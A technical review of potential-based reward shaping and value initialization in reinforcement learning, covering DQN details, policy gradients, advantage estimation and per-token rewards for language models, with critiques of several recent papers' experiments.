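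Updates still spread to unvisited states, as the last section showed, so even an exact offset may not last. To estimate roughly how quickly the optimism can fade, suppose the learner has found no reward, the network gives every state the same value, and it fits its targets fully each time before the learner copies its weights to the target network. On the chain, each copy then multiplies the value by 0.99. The learner copied its weights every 200 steps, so half the optimism is gone after 13,800 of 100,000 steps. In the maze, the learner used three-step targets and copied its weights every 1,000 steps, so half is gone after 23,000 of 1,000,000 steps. This may be one reason raising the bias helped on the chain but not in the maze, although the calculation ignores the novelty bonuses.

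Sun and colleagues assume instead that the network's outputs stay near zero for very unfamiliar inputs. In their appendix, they call this assumption mild and say that properly regularized networks can satisfy it in practice. The curve-fitting example shows that it can fail. The shift sets the starting level exactly, but how long unvisited states keep that level depends on the network.

### Three uses of a shift

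Sun and colleagues tested reward shifts in three settings. The first was offline learning, where the learner has only recorded data. If it overestimates an action that is missing from the data, nothing corrects the mistake, so starting with low Q-values should help. They added a constant to the rewards of two offline methods, BCQ and CQL, on simulated robots, with 10,000 recorded moves per dataset. Positive shifts improved learning and negative shifts made it worse. The constant was 8 in most tasks, but one task worked better with 1 and another with 50. This makes the constant hard to choose in practice, because a designer who can't run the robot has no easy way to compare values.

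The second setting was simulated robot control with TD3, an actor-critic method. The learner trained three Q-networks on the same data, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random for each episode to improve its policy. It beat plain TD3 on all five tasks. On most tasks it also beat a version with three unshifted networks, so the gain did not come only from having more networks. Widening the shifts or using seven networks made little difference.

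The third setting shows why random network distillation (RND), a popular exploration bonus, can backfire. RND trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network, and rewards the learner where the prediction is poor. At first the prediction is poor everywhere, so the bonus acts like a positive shift in reward and makes the starting values pessimistic. The bonus also rewards an action only after the learner has tried it, whereas an optimistic starting value leads the learner to try it.

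On Mountain Car and four small grid tasks, a DQN with the ordinary RND bonus did worse than a plain DQN. Subtracting 1 from the bonus made the RND agent better than the plain DQN, and subtracting 1.5 helped further. A shift of −0.5 also improved the plain DQN. Shifts between −1 and −2.5 worked well with RND, but much more negative shifts led to too much exploration. These grids were much smaller than Rashid and colleagues' maze, so optimism had less time to fade before the learner reached the goal.

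### Shifts in tasks that end

Sun and colleagues claim that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. As Müller and Kudenko point out, this is guaranteed only if episodes never end. A positive shift made the learner avoid the goal in the earlier example, and a negative shift can make it prefer a bad ending. In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, suppose going left from s1 ends the episode in a pit with zero reward. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes the pit worth −0.5 and walking to the goal worth −0.5 − 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5 = −0.545, so the optimal policy now goes into the pit. The earlier correction to the reward for the last move makes the goal better again.

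This affects the strength of some of Sun and colleagues' evidence. In their grid tasks, episodes end only at the goal or the time limit, so a penalty on each move simply adds to the incentive to reach the goal quickly. The clearest support comes from a simulated running robot that earns a reward of 1 only when it moves forward fast enough. Its episodes do not end early, and a shift of −0.5 sped up learning while a shift of 0.5 slowed it down.

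The evidence is weaker for robots whose episodes end when they fall. At γ = 0.99, adding 8 to every reward increases the discounted return lost by falling by up to 800, so some of the offline gains may come from a stronger incentive to stay upright. On a simulated humanoid, a shift of −5 improved final performance by 60%. Well-trained agents earn about 5 per step in this task, so the shift removed most of the reward for staying upright, and the improvement cannot be credited to exploration alone.

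Raising the output bias avoids this problem. It gives the learner the same initial optimism without changing any rewards, so it does not make any ending more attractive in the long run.

### Q-values from a language model

A network can also learn chosen Q-values directly. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4o to generate a list of states and actions with a Q-value for each. Helpful actions get positive values, and the others get zero or negative ones. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the method trains the Q-network to reproduce these values, and ordinary updates then correct them. Because the values depend on the action, they are closer to an action-dependent potential than to Φ(s).

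Wu's method uses TD3. On 20 control tasks, Wu reports an average improvement of 16.87% over the best baseline for each task and 55.39% over plain TD3. The main measure is the number of steps a learner needs to reach 80% of the best baseline's peak performance. On four robot-arm tasks, the method's peak performance was on average 253.80% higher than that of the better of Eureka and Text2Reward, which both use a language model to write the reward function.

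These figures are hard to interpret, partly because Wu's method starts 20 agents, drops the ten weakest early in training and averages the rest, while the paper describes no such selection for the baselines. The paper reports that selection reduced the total number of steps on the four robot-arm tasks from 1.53 million to about 1.3 million, or by 15%, which is close to the headline gain over the best baseline.

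The method also trains the policy network directly to prefer the suggested actions, and the paper does not test this separately from the Q-value training. Together, the two kinds of training clearly help, since TD3 succeeded on all four tasks with them but failed on three within a million steps without them. However, the four baselines in the main comparison (PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3) receive no advice, so the 16.87% does not show that giving advice through Q-values works better than giving it through rewards.

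The 253.80% is an average of gains between 39% and 406%. Wu limited Eureka to one round, although it normally improves its reward functions over several. Neither Eureka nor Text2Reward is potential-based, so this comparison provides no evidence about the shaping reward F. Neither result appears to have been independently replicated.

### Pretrained critics

More recent work takes the starting values or weights from a trained network. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) is the closest to Wiewiora's L′. A language model writes a policy that gives advice, and a network learns to imitate that policy. A second network then learns to predict the imitator's return V from each observation. The method copies the second network's earlier layers into a DQN and gives every action the same output weights and bias, so the DQN starts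 with Q(s,a) = V(s).

Kadkol and Wong chose this design because ordinary pretraining on demonstrations teaches the DQN only about the demonstrated actions. It then tends to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes and has to unlearn them. Starting from V gives the DQN higher values in more promising states but no initial preference among actions, like L′ with Φ = V.

Starting a nonlinear network from pretrained weights, as here, is not equivalent to shaping with V as the potential. To match shaping, the network would need a frozen copy of V as a fixed offset.

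Kadkol and Wong tested the method on a task with eight parts, in which the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. They made the advice worse by replacing one or two parts with random actions, and report that the learner still learned faster than an unaided DQN. But their learner also follows the advice for half of its exploratory moves, which the unaided DQN cannot do, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting values.

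A pretrained network can also help without any guess about values. *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write rough code for how a robot's state changes with each action, then uses that code to pretrain part of a Q-network. On five simulated robots, one learner's average score with this method was 1.20 instead of 0.87 after 250,000 steps, and 1.76 instead of 1.55 after a million, where scores are divided by a TD3 learner's score. The pretrained weights alone did not always work best, so the method mixes them with new random ones. No potential can have the same effect, because the pretraining changes how updates spread between states as well as the starting values.

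*Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a transformer network to predict Q\* in mazes small enough to store the Q-values in a table. Q-learning converged faster when the Q-values were initialized to these predictions than when they were initialized to zero.

These experiments compare a learner with prior knowledge to one without it, so they do not show whether the same knowledge would help more as shaping rewards. A direct test would train three learners with the same V, used as trainable starting weights in the first, a frozen offset in the second and a shaping potential in the third. The last two should learn identically, so the test would in effect show whether V should remain trainable.

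### Which parts of a DQN keep the match

The pseudocode in *Knowledge Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning via an RL-Specific GAN-Based Correspondence Function* (2022) includes the usual parts of a DQN that a tabular learner lacks. The learner stores transitions in a replay buffer, trains on random batches of them, and computes targets with a target network. It also uses the Huber loss, which grows quadratically with small errors but linearly with large ones, so a single surprising reward has less influence.

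The table compares a shaped DQN, L, with a DQN that has a fixed offset, L′. Both start from the same weights and set the potential to zero wherever they do not bootstrap.

| Part | Do L and L′ still match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Yes | L can compute F from the stored states, and both learners train on the same moves |
| Target network | Yes, if L′ adds Φ(s′) to its output | The offset is the same however old the weights are |
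| Targets that look several steps ahead | Yes, if L adds F at every step | The potentials in between cancel |
| Huber loss | Yes | It depends only on the TD error, which is the same |
| Adam or RMSProp | Yes | They scale each update using past gradients, which are the same |
| Limit on the size of the gradient | Yes | The gradients are the same, so the limit applies equally |
| Reward clipping after adding F | No | L loses part of F, while L′ keeps its whole offset |
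| Value normalization | No | The learners compute different averages from their targets |

Clipping is especially harmful with a large constant potential. With Φ = 100 and γ = 0.99, a move without a task reward has a shaping reward of −1. Entering a goal worth 1 gives a total reward of 1 − 100 = −99, and falling into a pit gives −100. If the code clips these totals to the range from −1 to 1, all three become −1, and the learner can no longer distinguish the goal from the pit by reward. As before, adding the shaping reward F after clipping avoids this.

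Value normalization subtracts a running average from the targets and divides by their running standard deviation, so that the network always learns numbers of a similar size. The targets of L are lower than those of L′ by Φ(s), so the two learners normalize differently. They match again if L′ subtracts Φ(s) from its targets before normalizing them and adds it back to the network's rescaled output. With a constant potential, both learners lose their optimism once the running average has adjusted, even when they match, because the constant changes only the average, which normalization removes.

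## Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

The learners so far estimate Q-values and use them to choose actions. A policy-gradient method instead learns the policy itself. It computes action probabilities from adjustable parameters θ and changes θ to make actions followed by high returns more likely. It has no Q-table to initialize, so the equivalence between shaping and Q-value initialization has no direct counterpart.

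In a policy-gradient method, the closest equivalent to a Q-table is a table of preferences h(s,a), from which a softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(h(s,a)). Adding Φ(s) to the preferences of all actions in s, as L′ does with its Q-values, would change neither the probabilities nor their gradients, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between preferences. In Q-learning, a potential influences earlier actions because the learner bootstraps from the next state's Q-values, but a policy-gradient learner never uses its preferences in s′ to estimate the value of s′.

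### The potential as a baseline

The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, makes this update after each episode:

θ ← θ + α Σ G_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

Here G_t is the discounted return from step t to the end of the episode, and the sum is over the steps. With shaping rewards and a terminal potential of zero, the potentials telescope from step t onward, so the return becomes G_t − Φ(s_t). The potential is therefore a baseline, a quantity that depends only on the state and that the learner subtracts from its returns. A baseline does not change the expected update, because the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1:

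Σ π(a|s) Φ(s) ∇log π(a|s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

Potential-based shaping changes only the variance of the updates, which it can increase or decrease. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove both points in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* and count them among the method's limitations.

Suppose a task has one state and two actions. Going left earns 10, going right earns 12, and either action ends the episode. The learner starts with equal preferences for the two actions. After each episode, the preference for right minus the preference for left changes by α times the shaped return if the learner went right, and by −α times the shaped return if it went left.

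| Φ | Shaped returns (left, right) | Change after left | Change after right | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 12 | −10α | +12α | α | 11α |
| 11 | −1, +1 | +α | +α | α | 0 |
| −100 | 110, 112 | −110α | +112α | α | 111α |

With Φ = 11, every episode moves the policy toward choosing right by the same amount. With the other two potentials, the average change is the same, but individual episodes vary widely around it. The learner would have to average 121 episodes without shaping, or 12,321 with Φ = −100, to bring the standard error down to the size of the average change.

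A noisy update can do lasting damage. With Φ = −100 and α = 0.1, a REINFORCE learner that goes left first lowers its relative preference for right by 11. It then goes right only about once in 60,000 episodes, and each further move left makes right even less likely. A Q-learner with the same potential also favors its first action, since L′ starts from −100 for both actions. But if it is ε-greedy and has α = 0.5, six tries of right raise its entry for right above 10, and the bad starting value no longer matters because learning has overwritten it. REINFORCE continues to subtract the same Φ(s) in every episode.

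The best baseline also changes as the policy improves, so a fixed potential cannot match it throughout training. Once the learner in the example goes right 90% of the time, the baseline that removes all the noise is 10.2.

In REINFORCE, Φ acts as a baseline, so it may use information that the policy doesn't have, and the expected update is still correct. With the fixed offsets discussed earlier, a bad potential permanently left the learner with the wrong action when the Q-function could not distinguish two states.

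### No guidance before the first success

Designers usually add shaping because rewards are sparse, and a baseline helps little in that case. Take the three-state chain with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and let going left from s1 end the episode in a pit with no reward. Suppose the learner goes right to s2, back to s1 and then into the pit. The shaping reward for the first move is 0.25, but this doesn't encourage going right, because REINFORCE uses the whole shaped return. That return is −0.2 whether the learner goes right or left from s1. If the two actions are equally likely, their updates in s1 cancel exactly.

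In every episode without a task reward, the shaped return from s is −Φ(s) whatever the learner did, so it contains no information about which action was better. A Q-learner on the same chain would already have raised its Q-value for going right from s1. A policy-gradient learner can use the potential in this way only if it gives the immediate shaping reward more weight than the later ones that cancel it, as actor-critic methods can.

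### The equivalence returns in the critic

An actor-critic method combines a policy, the actor, with a critic that estimates the value V(s) of each state under that policy. In the simplest version, both learn from the critic's TD error δ. As the section on the proof showed, this error is the same for a shaped critic and an unshaped one that starts higher by Φ. The actor's update is αδ∇log π(a|s), so by the same induction, two actors that start with the same parameters remain identical. Murphy states the 2003 theorem as an equivalence between shaping and starting the value function V(s) at Φ(s), which fits the critic better than a Q-learner.

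The match is exact if the critic is a table or has Φ as a fixed offset. Copying Φ into the starting weights of a neural network is generally not enough, for the reasons given earlier. In either case, the actor's starting policy is unchanged, so a designer who wants the learner to prefer moving right from its first move has to give that action a higher starting preference in the actor.

The critic lets the potential guide the actor before the first success. On the chain, if the critic starts at zero, the first move from s1 to s2 has a TD error δ of 0.25, so the actor becomes more likely to go right. Unlike the baseline in REINFORCE, this guidance fades, because the shaping reward no longer affects δ once the critic has learned the shaped task's values, which are the true values minus Φ(s).

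The actor can keep the effects for longer than a Q-learner because it accumulates its updates. A Q-learner derives its policy from its current table, so correcting the table corrects the policy. If the chain's potentials are reversed to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the first TD error for going right from s1 is −0.35, so the actor becomes less likely to go right. By the time the critic has corrected its values, the actor may rarely go right, so it collects little data that would help it recover.

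### Generalized advantage estimation

REINFORCE uses the whole return, and the simplest actor-critic uses one TD error. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, provide a range of methods between the two. Their estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average is

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

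where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). With λ = 0 this is a single TD error, and with λ = 1 it is G_t − V(s_t), the return minus a baseline.

Schulman and colleagues interpret the formula as reward shaping. Each δ is the task reward plus a shaping reward with the critic's estimate V as the potential. The learner adds up these shaped rewards with the "steeper" discount γλ in place of γ. Because the two discounts differ, the potentials no longer cancel. The shaping rewards contribute

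−V(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + γλV(s_{t+2}) + …]

The first term is a baseline. The other terms depend on the states that follow the action, so they can change the expected update. Apart from the baseline, A_t is the return that HuRL computes when it lowers the discount factor and substitutes an estimate for the missing rewards.

If V is exactly the value function of the current policy, the steeper discount does not bias the update. Every later δ then has an expected value of zero, so only the first δ carries information about the action, and the discounted terms add only noise. If V is wrong, a λ below 1 biases the update.

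A designer's potential Φ enters the advantage estimate in the same way. A learner with shaping rewards and a critic V computes the same estimate as an unshaped learner with the critic V + Φ, so L and L′ match for every λ. But λ determines how strongly Φ affects the actor. In the episode that ended in the pit, with γ = 0.9 and a critic of zeros, the advantage estimates for the two actions in s1 are as follows.

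| λ | Right, to s2 | Left, into the pit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

A lower λ gives more guidance if the potential is good and more bias if it is bad. The bias lasts until the critic learns to correct it, or permanently if a frozen Φ replaces the critic.

In experiments on simulated robots, the best values of λ were close to 1 but usually below it. For a two-legged robot learning to run, λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best over nine runs. For a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 gave too much bias. The learner in these experiments estimated the potential itself and kept improving it, so the results don't show which λ suits a fixed potential guessed by a designer.

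They also warn against updating the critic before the actor. If the critic fits the latest batch perfectly, every δ is zero and the actor learns nothing. A critic fitted to the batch's returns also contains information about the actions the learner took, so it is no longer a valid baseline for them.

The discount factor can also bias the policy gradient, even if the critic is perfect. Schulman and colleagues, for example, want to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards and use γ < 1 only to reduce noise. Shaping leaves the discounted advantages unchanged, so it does not remove this bias.

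### Potential-based advice about actions

Unlike a baseline, a potential that depends on the action biases the REINFORCE gradient. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that the shaped return becomes G_t − Φ(s_t,a_t), so the method penalizes the actions that the designer recommends. Adding Φ(s_t,a_t) back removes the bias, but it also cancels the advice and leaves ordinary REINFORCE.

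They therefore use an actor-critic method, with two forms of advice. Look-ahead advice uses the familiar γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), and the actor adds Φ(s,a) back to its TD error. Look-back advice has the shaping reward

Φ(s_t,a_t) − Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ

and the actor uses the TD error as it is, because the subtracted term does not depend on the current action.

The first test was a 10-by-10 grid with a puddle that the agent had to jump over, where each jump succeeded with probability 0.2. Two squares beside the goal looked identical to the agent but required different moves, so the best policy had to be partly random. The agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes with look-back advice, compared with 125 without advice. A potential on states alone helped slightly. Look-ahead advice helped at first, but the agent took about as long overall as it did with no advice.

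The second test was a version of Mountain Car in which the agent chooses how hard to push the car and is penalized for the energy it uses. The state potential rose with the car's position, and the action potential was 1 for pushing in the direction of travel and 0 otherwise. Each method was run ten times. The agent learned to reach the goal in one run without advice, two with the state potential, four with look-ahead advice and all ten with look-back advice. The other runs ended with the car standing still at the bottom of the valley. Ten runs are too few to distinguish one success from two, but the result for look-back advice is clear.

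Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness of look-ahead advice to poor estimates of the next action. The formulas suggest a further reason. Once the actor has added Φ(s,a) back, its update contains advice only about the next action, not the one just taken. The critic gradually learns to cancel the advice about the next action as well.

Look-back advice does reward the current action directly, and this reward may not be neutral. The shaping subtracts it one step later, but the critic's estimate at that point depends only on the current state, not on how the learner got there. Suppose left and right both lead to the same next state, right earns 0.5 more, and the advice wrongly gives left a potential of 1 and right 0. The critic learns the average subtraction for the next state and applies it to both actions. Left's bonus of 1 then outweighs right's extra 0.5, so the actor learns to go left,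 although left's full shaped return is lower. Xiao and colleagues write out their convergence proof only for look-ahead advice. In both of their experiments, the last action cannot be fully determined from the next state, so some of look-back's success may come from a bonus that potential-based shaping is supposed to rule out.

Novelty bonuses can be useful when exploration is hard. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies novelty bonuses converted so that they cannot change the optimal policy. One conversion subtracts all of an episode's bonuses on its last step. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, none of the converted bonuses tested beat the unconverted one. Most of these conversions make the bonus's expected contribution to the return independent of the current action, like a baseline, so the bonus gives a learner trained on complete returns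 no incentive to explore. Canceling a bonus at the end of a long episode can also require a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. Forbes and colleagues propose changing a bonus only where the critics' estimates indicate that it would change which action is best.

### Training language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it is trained with reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and there is usually no discounting. Some methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), need no critic because they sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average.

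If the method compares total rewards and the terminal potential is zero, shaping has no effect, because all the answers start from the same prompt and so lose the same amount, the prompt's potential. For example, if four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.4, the shaped totals are 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the average gives 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 with or without shaping. If the code keeps the potential of answers that a length limit cuts off, the answers no longer all lose the same amount, and promising but unfinished ones gain an advantage.

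In a method that computes a separate return from each step, the potential still acts as a baseline. Suppose Φ is the estimated chance that a partial solution to a math problem will end in a correct answer. Φ starts at 0.4, rises to 0.8 after a good first step, and falls to 0.1 after a mistake in the second. The third step gives a wrong answer. The shaped returns for the three steps are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.1. The mistake gets the largest penalty, but the good first step is also penalized, and it gets the right credit only on average over many answers. The immediate shaped rewards are 0.4, −0.7 and −0.1, which reward the good step and penalize the mistake without any averaging. Training on these rewards alone corresponds to λ = 0, so it depends on Φ being accurate.

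Normalizing step rewards can also break the cancellation. If the code subtracts the average step reward from each reward before summing them, the total depends on the number of steps.

*Beyond Imitation* uses the baseline argument to get a reward for every token from a model trained to reproduce demonstrations. It treats the model's logits, the scores from which a softmax computes the token probabilities, as soft Q-values. Then log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V is the soft value of the state. Without discounting, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), which gives

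log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log-probability of a token is thus a shaped version of r, the reward for which the trained model would be optimal. REINFORCE has the same expected gradient whether it uses r or the log-probability as the reward.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so their sum favors short answers. Since shaping cannot change the ranking of answers to a prompt, r must favor short answers too. The paper corrects this by subtracting the log-probability that a half-trained copy of the model gives the same token. It calls this copy a baseline, but the subtracted quantity depends on the chosen token, so it changes the expected gradient. The paper bounds the possible harm by 2H times the largest error in a token's reward, where H is the maximum length. With the experiments' 1,024 tokens, a per-token error of 0.001 could cancel a gain of 2.

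The experiments trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the same models before reinforcement learning. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, models trained with the full method won 57% to 67% of comparisons. Without the half-trained copy, the win rate fell to between 45% and 51%.

Two other comparisons test shaping as a baseline. In the first, the learner received r instead of the log-probabilities, which adds V(s_t) to each return. Its win rate was 1.8 to 7.1 points lower. Training on demonstrations does not determine V, because adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. The added potential is therefore partly arbitrary, and a bad baseline would cause such a drop.

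In the second, the learner received the whole reward at the end of the answer, and its win rate was 1.1 to 14.4 points lower. The paper describes this as a comparison of dense and sparse rewards, but it is also an example of potential-based shaping. The state contains all earlier tokens, so the sum of the rewards so far can serve as a potential, and shaping the final reward with it recovers the per-token rewards. Both versions have the same expected gradient, so in plain REINFORCE the gain from per-token rewards could come only from lower variance. But the implementation also clips its updates, which could affect the gain, and the reported scores include no measure of how much training runs vary.

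Of the values of γ tested, from 0.93 to 1, the method worked best with γ = 1, which means no discounting. This fits the derivation, which does not discount V(s′), so the potentials cancel only if the learner does not discount either.
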